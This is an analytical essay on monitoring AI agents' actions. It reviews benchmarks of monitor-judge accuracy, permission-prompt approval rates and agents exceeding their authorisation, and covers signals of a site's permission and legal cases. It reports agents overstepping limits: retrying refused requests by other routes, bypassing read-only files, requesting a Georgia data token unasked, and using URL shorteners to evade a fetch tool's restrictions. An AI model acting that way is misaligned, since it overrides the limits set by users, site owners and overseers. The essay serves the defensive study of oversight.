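| Allow | Call 10, which repeats a search with a field that the portal itself suggested | Nothing stops the call if the monitor is wrong |
| Slow down | A collection that runs to thousands of reports | Call 12 needs only one request |
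| Narrow the request | Call 9, by asking for documented fields instead of "all" | The monitor must know which narrower request would still be useful |
| Ask the user | Call 11, to find out whether drafts count | The user can't give the county's permission |
| Block | Call 12 | The agent may try another route |
| Review afterwards | The whole run, to improve later decisions | The agent already has the draft |

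A narrower alternative is easiest to find when the user's request already states the limit. In a case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch.

What the agent does after a block also matters. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer path without bypassing it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands control to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials. In those cases, a false alarm leads to little more than a retry. But there is good reason to limit the number of attempts, because an agent that bypasses the county's refusal might well bypass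 a monitor's, and Caldwell and colleagues point out that a judge with no record of earlier calls lets an agent try variations until one passes.

Some actions may be too dangerous to leave to judgement. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do this has to run the command themselves or leave auto mode.

Reviewing flags afterwards works only if the reviewers take them seriously. While checking its training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

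### How readily people approve permission prompts

Asking the user for permission works only if the user reads the prompt. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer should also approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them are harmless.

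An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected six that auto mode had allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110. The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

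The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, though, so the kind of work they did may explain part of the difference.

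People are more willing to say no to other kinds of requests. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections were probably about preferences, but a plan gives the user something substantial to consider. At the portal, asking the user once at the start whether they want unpublished drafts would probably get a more careful answer than prompting them before each of the 12 calls.

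## What the user's request tells the monitor

If the user specifies whether drafts count, neither the agent nor its monitor has to guess. Many requests don't specify such details, so the monitor has to infer the limits of the task from what the user did write. ScopeJudge, the source of several error rates used above, measures how well judges make this inference and how much other context helps them.

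### Five amounts of context

To build the benchmark, Caldwell and colleagues took 100 trajectories from hacking agents based on five models. The shortest had 6 tool calls and the longest had 170. Each task came with limits, such as a host that the agent must not touch. Caldwell and colleagues didn't add violations to the 4,897 calls, so the base rate of 7.7 percent is roughly how often agents broke the limits in these tasks.

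Eight language models then judged the calls one at a time, as if none had run yet. Each model did this in five settings, which differed in what the model received besides the proposed call. The right-hand column shows each setting for call 12 of the records-portal example, in which the agent requests the refused report through an older address.

| Setting | What the judge receives | What this adds at call 12 |
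|---|---|---|
| Policy only | A general policy | Nothing specific to the task |
| Request | The policy and the user's request | The user wants inspection reports from 2025 |
| Request and calls | The same, plus the agent's earlier calls | The agent has already requested report 4107 at another address |
| Summarised results | The same, plus a summary of each result | The report is a draft, and the county refused it |
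| Everything | The full trajectory, including the agent's reasoning | The agent's reasons for trying the older address |

With only the policy, the judges had a median recall of 0.5 percent. Adding the user's request raised recall to between 60 and 94 percent, depending on the judge.

The request clearly matters, but the policy's wording probably explains part of the jump. The policy listed a few suspicious techniques, such as reusing credentials, but the judge's main task was to compare each call with the user's instruction, which it didn't have in the first setting. With firmer prohibitions in the policy, the judge might catch more violations, though the policy still couldn't include a host that one particular client has put off limits.

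The policy also illustrates the difficulty of writing a general rule about enumeration. It allows reconnaissance of documented addresses unless the user forbids it, but lists "brute-force enumeration" as a violation. The portal's documentation explains how to fetch a report by its number, so calls 3 to 8 could fall under either rule. Six guesses hardly seem like brute force, but the policy doesn't specify how many would count.

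To compare judges, Caldwell and colleagues combined precision and recall into a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. A judge that flagged every call would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 7.7 percent and its F1 only 0.14. These are the full results for the two judges that Caldwell and colleagues recommend:

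| Judge and setting | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls flagged | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, policy only | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.1% | $0.79 |
| GLM-5.2, request | 40.3% | 78.8% | 0.53 | 15.1% | $1.38 |
| GLM-5.2, request and calls | 50.1% | 87.2% | 0.64 | 13.3% | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2, summarised results | 50.7% | 86.3% | 0.64 | 13.0% | $4.81 |
| GLM-5.2, everything | 52.9% | 86.2% | 0.66 | 12.6% | $6.01 |
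| Claude Opus 4.8, policy only | 54.5% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.2% | $6.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request | 38.6% | 94.2% | 0.55 | 18.8% | $4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request and calls | 44.6% | 86.0% | 0.59 | 14.7% | $9.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, summarised results | 44.5% | 85.5% | 0.59 | 14.7% | $16.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, everything | 46.1% | 84.1% | 0.60 | 13.9% | $17.64 |

For most uses, Caldwell and colleagues suggest giving GLM-5.2 the user's request and the agent's earlier calls. If a single missed violation would be unacceptable, they suggest giving Claude Opus 4.8 only the request. This setup catches 94 percent of violations, but it also flags almost a fifth of all calls, and someone has to handle those flags.

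### When more history makes a judge worse

Adding the agent's earlier calls raised F1 for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 but lowered it for the other six judges. Even for Opus, recall fell. Some of the other judges changed much more:

| Judge | Precision, request only | Precision, with earlier calls | Recall, request only | Recall, with earlier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 58.3% | 80.8% | 42.8% |
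| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.4% | 26.2% | 90.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 39.0% | 43.2% | 80.1% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.9% | 28.4% | 86.5% | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 32.9% | 30.9% | 59.9% | 49.5% |

With the history, the judges got worse in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more lenient, flagging 5.6 percent of calls instead of 14.7 percent, though a larger share of its flags were correct. GPT-5.4-mini flagged slightly more calls and was right less often.

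The experiment doesn't explain these changes. When Anthropic found that extra context made auto mode's judge worse, it suggested two reasons, that a shorter transcript is easier to read and that it gives the agent's framing less influence. Only the first reason could apply here, because the judges received the calls without the agent's comments. A violation may also look more normal when it follows thirty similar steps.

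Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination of judge and setting only once, so small differences, such as the one between GLM-5.2's F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.66, may be noise. Sonnet's recall fell by 38 percentage points, which is much too large a drop to dismiss as noise. Anyone building a monitor should therefore test the judge they plan to use with the context it will receive.

### How often experts disagree

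The five penetration testers who labelled the calls disagreed on 11.9 percent of them, or about 580. A majority considered only about 377 calls violations, so it must have labelled many of the disputed calls "harmless".

Caldwell and colleagues also scored each expert against the majority of the other four, as if the expert were a judge. The average F1 was 0.78, ranging from 0.63 to 0.89. The best language model scored 0.66, slightly above the lowest expert but well below the average. An F1 of 1 would be an unreasonable target, because a judge would have to match the majority even on calls where the experts disagreed.

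This means that some of a monitor's "false alarms" are cases that one or two professionals would also have flagged. Caldwell and colleagues found evidence of this when they tested a different judge on whether each of the 100 runs contained any violation. At least one expert had marked a violation in eight of the judge's nine false positives. Sending such a case to a person is reasonable, but that person may not settle the question either.

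### The same judge when violations are rare

In ordinary use, violations should make up much less than 7.7 percent of calls. If 0.1 percent of calls were violations, GLM-5.2, given the request and earlier calls, would raise about 87 correct alarms and 7,200 false ones per 100,000 calls, so about 1.2 percent of its alarms would be correct.

The next table applies Bayes' rule to three judges, assuming that their recall and false positive rates stay the same.

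| Base rate | GLM-5.2, request and calls | Claude Opus 4.8, request only | Claude Sonnet 4.6, request and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7%, as in ScopeJudge | 50% | 39% | 58% |
| 1% | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| False positive rate | 7.2% | 12.5% | 2.6% |

Sonnet has the best precision in every row, but it misses more than half of the violations. For GLM-5.2 to reach 50 percent precision at a base rate of 0.1 percent, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent, roughly 80 times lower than it is now.

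GLM-5.2 would raise three or four false alarms in a harmless run of 49 calls, the average length in ScopeJudge. If the errors were independent, 97 percent of harmless runs of that length would have at least one false alarm.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary work. The harmless calls in ScopeJudge came from agents working close to a forbidden host or action, and an agent reading a county's website should be easier for a judge to clear. Auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4 percent on real coding sessions suggests that much lower rates are possible.

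### What agents do with a stated limit

A clear limit helps a monitor recognise a violation, but the agent may still commit it. Caldwell and colleagues measured how often agents do so in ScopeBench, the suite of 30 tasks that also produced the ScopeJudge trajectories. In every task, the agent can reach the goal only by breaking a limit that the user has stated. The goal is a secret code that the agent can get only by breaking that limit, so submitting the code proves the violation.

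Eight models attempted each task several times, both with and without the limits. The runs without limits measure how capable a model is. The runs with limits measure its adherence, the share of runs in which no call crossed the boundary.

Adherence ranged from 34.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.7 percent for Trinity-Large-Thinking. Trinity completed only 12.2 percent of the tasks even when nothing was off limits, so its adherence may be high because it often failed to get near the boundary. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most capable model, completing 81.1 percent under the same condition, and still had an adherence of 70 percent, so a model that is better at hacking isn't necessarily less restrained.

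Checking only whether the agent submitted the code would have missed most of the 558 runs that Caldwell and colleagues counted as violations. Agents submitted the code in 227 of them. In another 46, the agent obtained the code but didn't submit it. In the remaining 285, a judge that read the trajectory concluded that the agent had crossed the boundary without finding the code.

That judge flagged too many runs. An expert checked 100 runs in which the agent hadn't submitted the code, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. The expert confirmed 36 of the flags and found no violations in the unflagged runs. Correcting for these errors raises Sonnet's adherence to 38.1 percent and Trinity's to 95.6 percent.

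The helpdesk task shows how a monitor can use the request to distinguish two calls that a simple rule would treat alike. The user asks the agent to check whether an ordinary staff account can read a restricted ticket, as described in a bug report, without changing any ticket's owner, queue or status.

Requesting the ticket is therefore in scope, but reassigning it in order to read it is a violation. Both actions use GET, the HTTP method that normally only reads data, and the site's documentation lists both addresses. A fixed rule allowing all GET requests to documented addresses would let the violation through, and a judge that looked only for attempts to read restricted data might block the authorised test.

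The request is clear to a careful reader, but it describes the review as covering tickets "visible to this account", which a literal judge could take to exclude the restricted one. Caldwell and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their graders a separate description of what was forbidden, but a monitor in ordinary use has only the request.

The helpdesk request authorises an attempt to read something restricted. At the portal, the user asked for reports, not a test of the county's access controls, so that request gives the agent no similar reason to keep trying after the refusal.

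### How to write limits

After the break-ins during its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic advised testers to list targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also advised them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".

The claim that there was no internet connection was false in those evaluations, and Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real. An instruction not to use the internet would have applied whether or not the connection worked. A monitor could also have enforced that instruction, whereas the claim might lead it to treat real traffic as simulated. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it comes from studying a few incidents, not from an experiment comparing the two wordings.

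There is better evidence that stating a limit changes what agents do. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway. Another language model then continued each session, writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only.

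With no written rule, the three models Lim and Neo tested bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. Lim and Neo then added a project instruction not to edit read-only files or change their permissions. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 runs. In one of those runs, Kimi K3 described the rule as a hard constraint and concluded that it needed to work around it.

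An agent could mistake a bare error message for a fault it should repair, but the written rule makes that mistake much harder to excuse. A 403 from the portal is more explicit than a file error, but an agent that keeps trying to complete the collection might still treat it as a fault to repair.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compared requests with and without a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. The researchers ran Claude Code with three different models on 76 tasks. Agents went out of scope in 0 to 3.9 percent of runs with the paragraph, compared with 15.8 to 21.1 percent without it. The effect may be much smaller in general. When the researchers also varied other features of the tasks, the difference for one model shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

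These rates are far below those in ScopeBench, where agents often crossed limits the user had stated. One likely reason is that Qu and colleagues' tasks had a permitted way to finish. Anthropic advises testers to confirm that a task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't.

A user can create a dead end by accident. At the portal, someone who asks for "every 2025 report" has set a goal that the agent may be unable to reach without taking the refused draft. A safer request would be:

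> Collect the county's 2025 restaurant inspection reports from its records portal. You may request reports by number and try different search values. Do not request drafts. If the portal refuses a request, do not try to get the same item another way. List anything you could not get.

This request allows calls 3 to 10 and forbids call 12. Its last sentence lets the agent finish with an incomplete collection. The request also makes call 11 a violation, because the result of call 10 had already shown that report 4107 is a draft. A judge that receives only the request and the calls can't detect this violation, so enforcing even a clear limit may require some information from the results.

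Formal language seems to matter less than content. In ScopeBench, Caldwell and colleagues wrote each set of limits both as a casual message and as a formal programme brief. Across all eight models, the violation rate differed by only 0.4 percentage points between the two versions. Claude Opus 4.8 violated the casually worded limits about 11 percentage points more often, but with 30 tasks this could be chance.

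### Requests that state no limits

In the records-portal example, the user states no limits in the original request, which is probably normal for data collection. The user names a subject and perhaps a source, and the agent chooses the addresses, the parameters and the number of requests.

A strict monitor can treat an action as unauthorised unless the user has approved it. Anthropic tells auto mode's judge to apply this rule to anything the agent chooses on its own. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the judge should block the cancellation, because the job could belong to someone else.

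Taken literally, this rule would stop nearly every call at the portal, since the user didn't name any of the addresses. In practice, the judge first checks whether a call matches one of its rules about dangerous actions, so ordinary reading should pass. The rule is useful for judging deletions and data sharing, but gives little guidance on which data the agent may read.

Judges also make more mistakes when a request is vague. For the stress test of auto mode described in the previous section, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the action or the level of risk was not. The judge made far more errors of both kinds on these requests than on ordinary coding work, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so vagueness may not explain the whole gap.

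*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence from outside security and coding. It presents 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, shopping, healthcare and office work, developed from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as finishing it, and which actions would go beyond it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account.

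Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, although every task had a permitted way to finish. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. Ordinary pressures led to violations in 23.5 percent of runs, compared with 17.6 percent for planted malicious instructions. A monitor that looks only for hijacked agents would therefore miss many of these violations.

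Agents that consulted the user before finishing went beyond their authorisation in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that didn't. The simulated user refused any proposal that exceeded the request, so asking gave the agent a chance to learn the limit. The difference doesn't prove that asking prevents violations, though, since more cautious agents may also ask more often.

Agents may not ask often enough by themselves. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, reports that models ask less often while carrying out a task than their own judgements suggest they should. A monitor could make up for this by requiring a question when the request leaves something important open, but it would have to be selective. SteerBench-Work, another benchmark that *DelegationBench* cites, found that models judging a proposed action held back authorised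 work much more often than they let unsafe work through. However, in the test by Ji and colleagues, Auto mode's judge missed violations at a higher rate than it blocked harmless actions, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the judge and the tasks.

Asking users to set general rules in advance is not an easy solution either. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no background in software. Some chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as deleting something or accessing private information. They then supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request.

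Participants who set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action without setting rules first.

Yan's categories were very broad, and without knowing the task, it is hard to say whether an agent should "never" access private information. A question about one task, such as whether the user wants unpublished drafts, may be easier to answer.

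Even a clear answer can leave the user's wishes uncertain. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that software can only estimate what a user intends, not verify it, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind, even after the action. The paper therefore objects to products that advertise "verified" intent and recommends showing the user an estimate with a confidence level.

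This objection to the word "verified" is sound, but monitoring often doesn't require knowing what the user privately wants. If the user wrote "Do not request drafts", the monitor can enforce that instruction whatever the user's reason for it. The objection is more serious when the request doesn't mention the action at all. The user at the portal may never have thought about drafts, in which case there was no intention about them for the monitor to detect.

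### How far results from security testing apply

ScopeJudge's most general finding is that a judge needs the user's request, and this should apply to data collection. Calls 3 to 8 make sense if the user asked for inspection reports but much less sense if the user asked for the county's opening hours, and the judge can't tell these cases apart without the request.

The size of the improvement may not carry over. In ScopeJudge, the request contained the limits the agent might break. A request to collect reports may contain none, so showing it to the judge would help the judge recognise irrelevant calls but not necessarily overreach. For example, call 12 retrieves a 2025 inspection report, or at least a draft of one, so it appears to do what the user asked.

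Adding summaries of tool results hardly changed the performance of GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8, perhaps because they already had the limits from the request. A judge could need the results much more at the portal, where the refusal appears only in the result of call 11. But reading the results would expose the judge to text planted by an attacker, a risk that Caldwell and colleagues did not test.

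Many of the studies also measure the wrong kind of action for judging data collection. Ji and colleagues tested only actions that changed something. Qu and colleagues counted an out-of-scope read as a violation only if the location was on a list of sensitive ones, such as files with access keys. Neither study would cover an agent that collected ten thousand records when the user wanted one hundred, if it changed nothing and read no listed location.

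Finally, the labels may be less reliable. Penetration testers did not always agree, even though they work with written limits and are used to deciding what those limits allow. People labelling data collection would often have no written limits, so they might well disagree more.

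## What the website or server permits

A user can ask an agent to get the draft of report 4107, but only the county can permit it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an American appeals court illustrated this distinction with a man who wants to fetch a friend's jewellery from a safe deposit box. The friend agrees and lends him the key, but he arrives at the bank with a shotgun, and the bank throws him out and bans him. To go back in, he needs permission from both the bank and his friend.

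Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and Facebook users had agreed to let it use their accounts. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched to other addresses. The court held that Power broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, by continuing after the letter, even though the users had consented.

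Users can often give an agent access they already have. If the county lets restaurant owners log in to read drafts about their own restaurants, an owner could ask an agent to do so, unless the county bars automated use of those accounts. Nothing in the records-portal example suggests that the user has such an account.

### Signals a monitor can read

A monitor usually can't ask the site's owner what is permitted, so it has to infer this from what the site publishes and how the site responds.

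| Signal | Strength as evidence | How an agent can respect it | How an agent can go around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Strong | Use the user's own account | Use someone else's password |
| Token | Strong if the owner chooses who gets one | Apply for one on the current terms | Use one found in another person's code |
| Fee | Strong | Pay, if the user agrees | Get the paid data by a route that skips payment |
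| Refusal | Strong for the item refused | Stop, or ask the owner | Try another address |
| Rate limit | Strong, but only about speed | Wait | Spread requests over many network addresses |
| robots.txt | Weak on authorisation, clearer on the owner's wishes | Skip the listed pages | Change the crawler's name |
| Terms of use | Moderate, and often vague | Follow them, or ask | Create a new account after a ban |
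| Published interface | Strong evidence of permission | Use it as documented | Call internal functions through it |
| Bug-bounty scope | Strong, but only for security testing | Stay on the listed systems | Test an unlisted system |

A token is a string of characters that a program sends with a request to show that it is allowed to make that request. Some sites issue tokens automatically to anyone who asks, mainly to count requests, while others reserve them for approved or paying customers. The fact that a server accepts a token is therefore weak evidence that the owner permits the access. The monitor needs to know how the agent got the token and who the site's owner meant to give tokens to.

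A fee is an unusual restriction because the owner will give the data to anyone who pays. Taking the data without paying reveals nothing private, so a monitor that checks only for private information will miss it. The agent also needs the user's approval to pay, since a request to collect data doesn't automatically authorise spending.

Refusals are clearer, but a site may refuse a particular visitor rather than withhold the item from everyone. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes small, informal tests of Claude Code in September 2026, in which CNN's site returned a 451 to Claude and a normal page to an ordinary request. A 451 officially means that a page is unavailable for legal reasons, but for a monitor the exact code matters less than the fact that the site turned Claude away while serving other visitors. An agent could probably get the page by pretending to be an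 ordinary browser, but that would be evading a refusal just as much as using another address would.

Some of the refusals in Saxton's tests came from Anthropic rather than the sites. Claude Code checks a site's host name against a blocklist before it sends anything, and it refused to open Reddit and the BBC. Those refusals are evidence of what Anthropic allows its agent to do, not of what Reddit or the BBC would have permitted.

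A site that receives too many requests from an agent can return an HTTP 429 error, often with the number of seconds to wait. This error limits how fast the agent may collect data, and an agent that waits has complied. At a limit of 60 requests a minute, it could still fetch 6,000 reports in 100 minutes.

Many sites also have a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers should avoid. RFC 9309, the 2022 standard for the format, states that these rules "are not a form of access authorization". If the server returns a 404 for the file, crawlers may visit anything. If it returns an error in the 500s, they must assume that the whole site is off limits. The standard also warns that listing a path reveals it to everyone, so using robots.txt to hide a folder can expose it to intruders.

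A monitor can learn what a site's owner wants from its robots.txt file, and an agent that ignores the file without a good reason is at least being rude. It is less clear whether the rules cover an agent that opens a single page at its user's request. An agent that requests reports one after another by number is much more like a crawler.

Terms of use can be more specific than robots.txt, but they are harder to apply. They may ban all "automated access" on a site that also publishes an API, or apply only to account holders. A judge monitoring an agent could read the terms before a run and extract the relevant rules, such as a ban on bulk downloads. It should ask about ambiguous clauses, because blocking on every broad clause would rule out much ordinary research.

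Documentation for a public interface is the best evidence that the owner permits a call. The county's documentation explains how to fetch a report by its number, so it covers calls 3 to 8 even though some of the report numbers are blank. The same server also answers calls that the documentation doesn't cover, such as the request to the older address.

A bug-bounty programme invites outsiders to look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems and usually pays for useful reports. Its scope lists the systems they may test and often rules out certain methods, such as overloading a server. Within that scope, enumeration and fuzzing may be what the owner wants. But permission to check whether strangers can read customer records doesn't extend to downloading all of them, so a bug-bounty scope does little to justify an agent collecting data for some other purpose.

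### How sites recognise agents

A site can set separate rules for agents only if it can recognise them. The simplest way is to check the name an agent gives in its User-Agent header, but any program can put any name there.

Web Bot Auth makes this kind of declaration harder to fake. The agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key, and the agent signs part of each request with a matching secret key. The site uses the published key to check the signature. Someone without the secret key can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature. A valid signature is better evidence than the written declarations that some network scanners use, but like them, it identifies who runs the agent and not what the user wants with the data. A site could reasonably give a known operator's agents a higher rate limit, but it would still have to check whether each user may read the record requested.

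Signing is also voluntary, so *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested whether sites could recognise agents that don't identify themselves. The researchers built a decoy website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, each completed 1,000 runs, and 56 students provided 546 more. They recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser and 50 features of how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

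The browser features were of limited use when several agents ran on the same browser, but behaviour was much more distinctive. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page. The resulting classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one.

These results may not last, since developers could make their agents type and scroll more like people. The test runs also came from the same website and tasks as the training runs. The method wouldn't work on the agent in the records-portal example if that agent sends its requests directly, because there would be no mouse or keyboard activity to measure. Wang and colleagues designed the method to detect agents regardless of intent, so even with a perfect version, the county would learn only that an agent had visited.

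Because an action monitor is already watching a known agent, it can instead use identification to check that the agent doesn't hide what it is. If a site refuses a request and the agent repeats it, changing only how it identifies itself so that it appears to be an ordinary browser, the change is visible in the tool call.

### The Georgia vote counts

In 2026, one of Anthropic's agents got data from the US state of Georgia in a way that the company considered a violation, though Georgia's officials disagreed.

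EconoTimes' *Claude’s Georgia Data Hub Query Returned Aggregate Counts, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic was using Claude Mythos 5 to pull public data for a statistics project. Claude found old instructions online for requesting a token to a state dashboard, requested one and used it to query a database without paying the usual fee. An Anthropic spokesperson told Curi and Isenstadt that the model had requested the token "without being asked to" and that the company had since taken steps to block such actions.

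Claude retrieved only totals. Anthropic said Claude had not entered the voter registration system, changed any records or obtained any individual's record. The company added that anyone could work out the same totals from voter data that Georgia sells (Wickert and Groves, 2026, *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data*).

Georgia agreed about what Claude hadn't accessed but disputed that it had bypassed anything. WSB-TV's *Georgia Secretary of State says AI bot had no access to sensitive voter information* (2026) reports that the Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger, confirmed that Claude had used his office's website and data hub and insisted it had retrieved only public data. "Accessing public information is not a hack, and pretending otherwise is reckless and dangerous," he said, according to Tech Times UK. His office described the data hub as free and said Anthropic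 had confirmed that its agent did not bypass a paywall.

That is hard to reconcile with the first reports. Curi and Isenstadt attributed the paywall claim to Georgia officials and Anthropic, and Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) attributed it to a statement from Anthropic. But the passages these reports quote directly from Anthropic mention a token and a fee and do not use the word "paywall".

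Both sides could be partly right. Georgia may sell the detailed voter data but publish some totals from it for free, so Claude could have obtained free figures in an unusual way. But Anthropic said the dashboard itself contained information that normally costs money. EconoTimes notes that the state had not specified which dataset Claude queried, so the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

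Accounts of the setting also differ. An early version of the story, Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* (2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that this happened "in a training run". The later statement describes internal use for a statistics project, which fits the account of a researcher with a task. The difference affects what a monitor could have known, because a researcher's request is evidence of what a real user wanted, while a training task may have no real user behind it.

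Suppose a monitor had checked the call that requested the token. The user had asked for public data, but "public" can mean available to anyone or free to anyone. The instructions came from a real web page, but they were old. The server then issued the token, which a careless monitor might take as consent. If the trajectory included a page with the price, the monitor would have had good grounds to stop the agent and ask. Without such a page, the age of the instructions would probably have been the only warning.

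### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic had already described the incident, without naming Georgia, in its 9 October report on unintended actions. It was in the group of cases involving data behind a token or a fee. The other three groups covered running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and using URL shorteners to get around limits in Claude's fetch tool.

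A URL shortener replaces a web address with a short one that forwards visitors to the original, so a tool that checks only the address it receives may not recognise where the link leads. In the shortener cases described in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the restriction was Anthropic's, and the destination site may have allowed the visit. The shortening services were also affected, and according to the article, the operator of one of them, da.gd, contacted Anthropic about it. A monitor therefore has to consider whose restriction a call would break and whose service it would use to do so.

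Most of the cases came from a review of transcripts that Anthropic began in July. The review first covered cybersecurity tests, where internet access was supposed to be off, and then expanded to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had already reported, and when it found no more of those, it looked for milder ones. The review was still going on when the report came out.

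Rijo points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so readers can't use it to estimate how often this kind of overreach happens. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools caught such behaviour reliably. The tools blocked every case in the report, which is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The test also didn't measure how many legitimate requests the tools would block.

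### Open and closed access in court

Courts have ruled on when reading data from someone else's computer counts as breaking in. Their rulings don't bind a monitor, which can be stricter than the law, but they are useful here because they involve situations similar to the portal.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, did not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he used his valid login to look up a licence plate in return for about $5,000. His purpose was improper, but his login entitled him to use that database. The court described the question as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may or may not enter a given part of a computer. It left open whether limits written into contracts and policies count as gates, or only technical barriers.

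In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave, and LinkedIn ordered it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in 2022 that hiQ had probably not acted "without authorization", because anyone could read the profiles without logging in. The same court had decided the Power Ventures case, which it distinguished partly because Facebook's data was behind a login. But later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment as part of a settlement. Terms of use can therefore have serious consequences even where hacking law doesn't apply.

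In 2010, Daniel Spitler noticed that AT&T's website would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the serial number of the iPad's SIM card. He wrote a program that pretended to be an iPad and guessed one serial number after another, and it collected about 114,000 addresses. Andrew Auernheimer, who had worked with him, passed the addresses to the news site Gawker. A jury convicted Auernheimer, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

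An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. It did not decide whether the guessing was illegal, although it remarked that no evidence at trial showed the program had got past a password or similar barrier. The case therefore does not establish whether enumeration is legal or a crime, though people sometimes cite it as proof of one or the other.

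The closest match to the records portal is a 2018 case in Nova Scotia, Canada, where a 19-year-old downloaded about 7,000 documents from the province's freedom-of-information website by changing the number at the end of the address. The province had released most of them to the public, but about 250 contained personal information it had meant to keep private. Police searched his family's home and arrested him. He said he had assumed everything on the site was public, and police dropped the case a few weeks later. The province's privacy commissioner later blamed the government for failing to check the system properly before launching it.

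The teenager's requests were the same kind as calls 3 to 8. A monitor that flagged them as an attack would have repeated the police's mistake, but one that allowed them would have let private information out. The harm came from the province's error, and the addresses didn't show which documents were affected.

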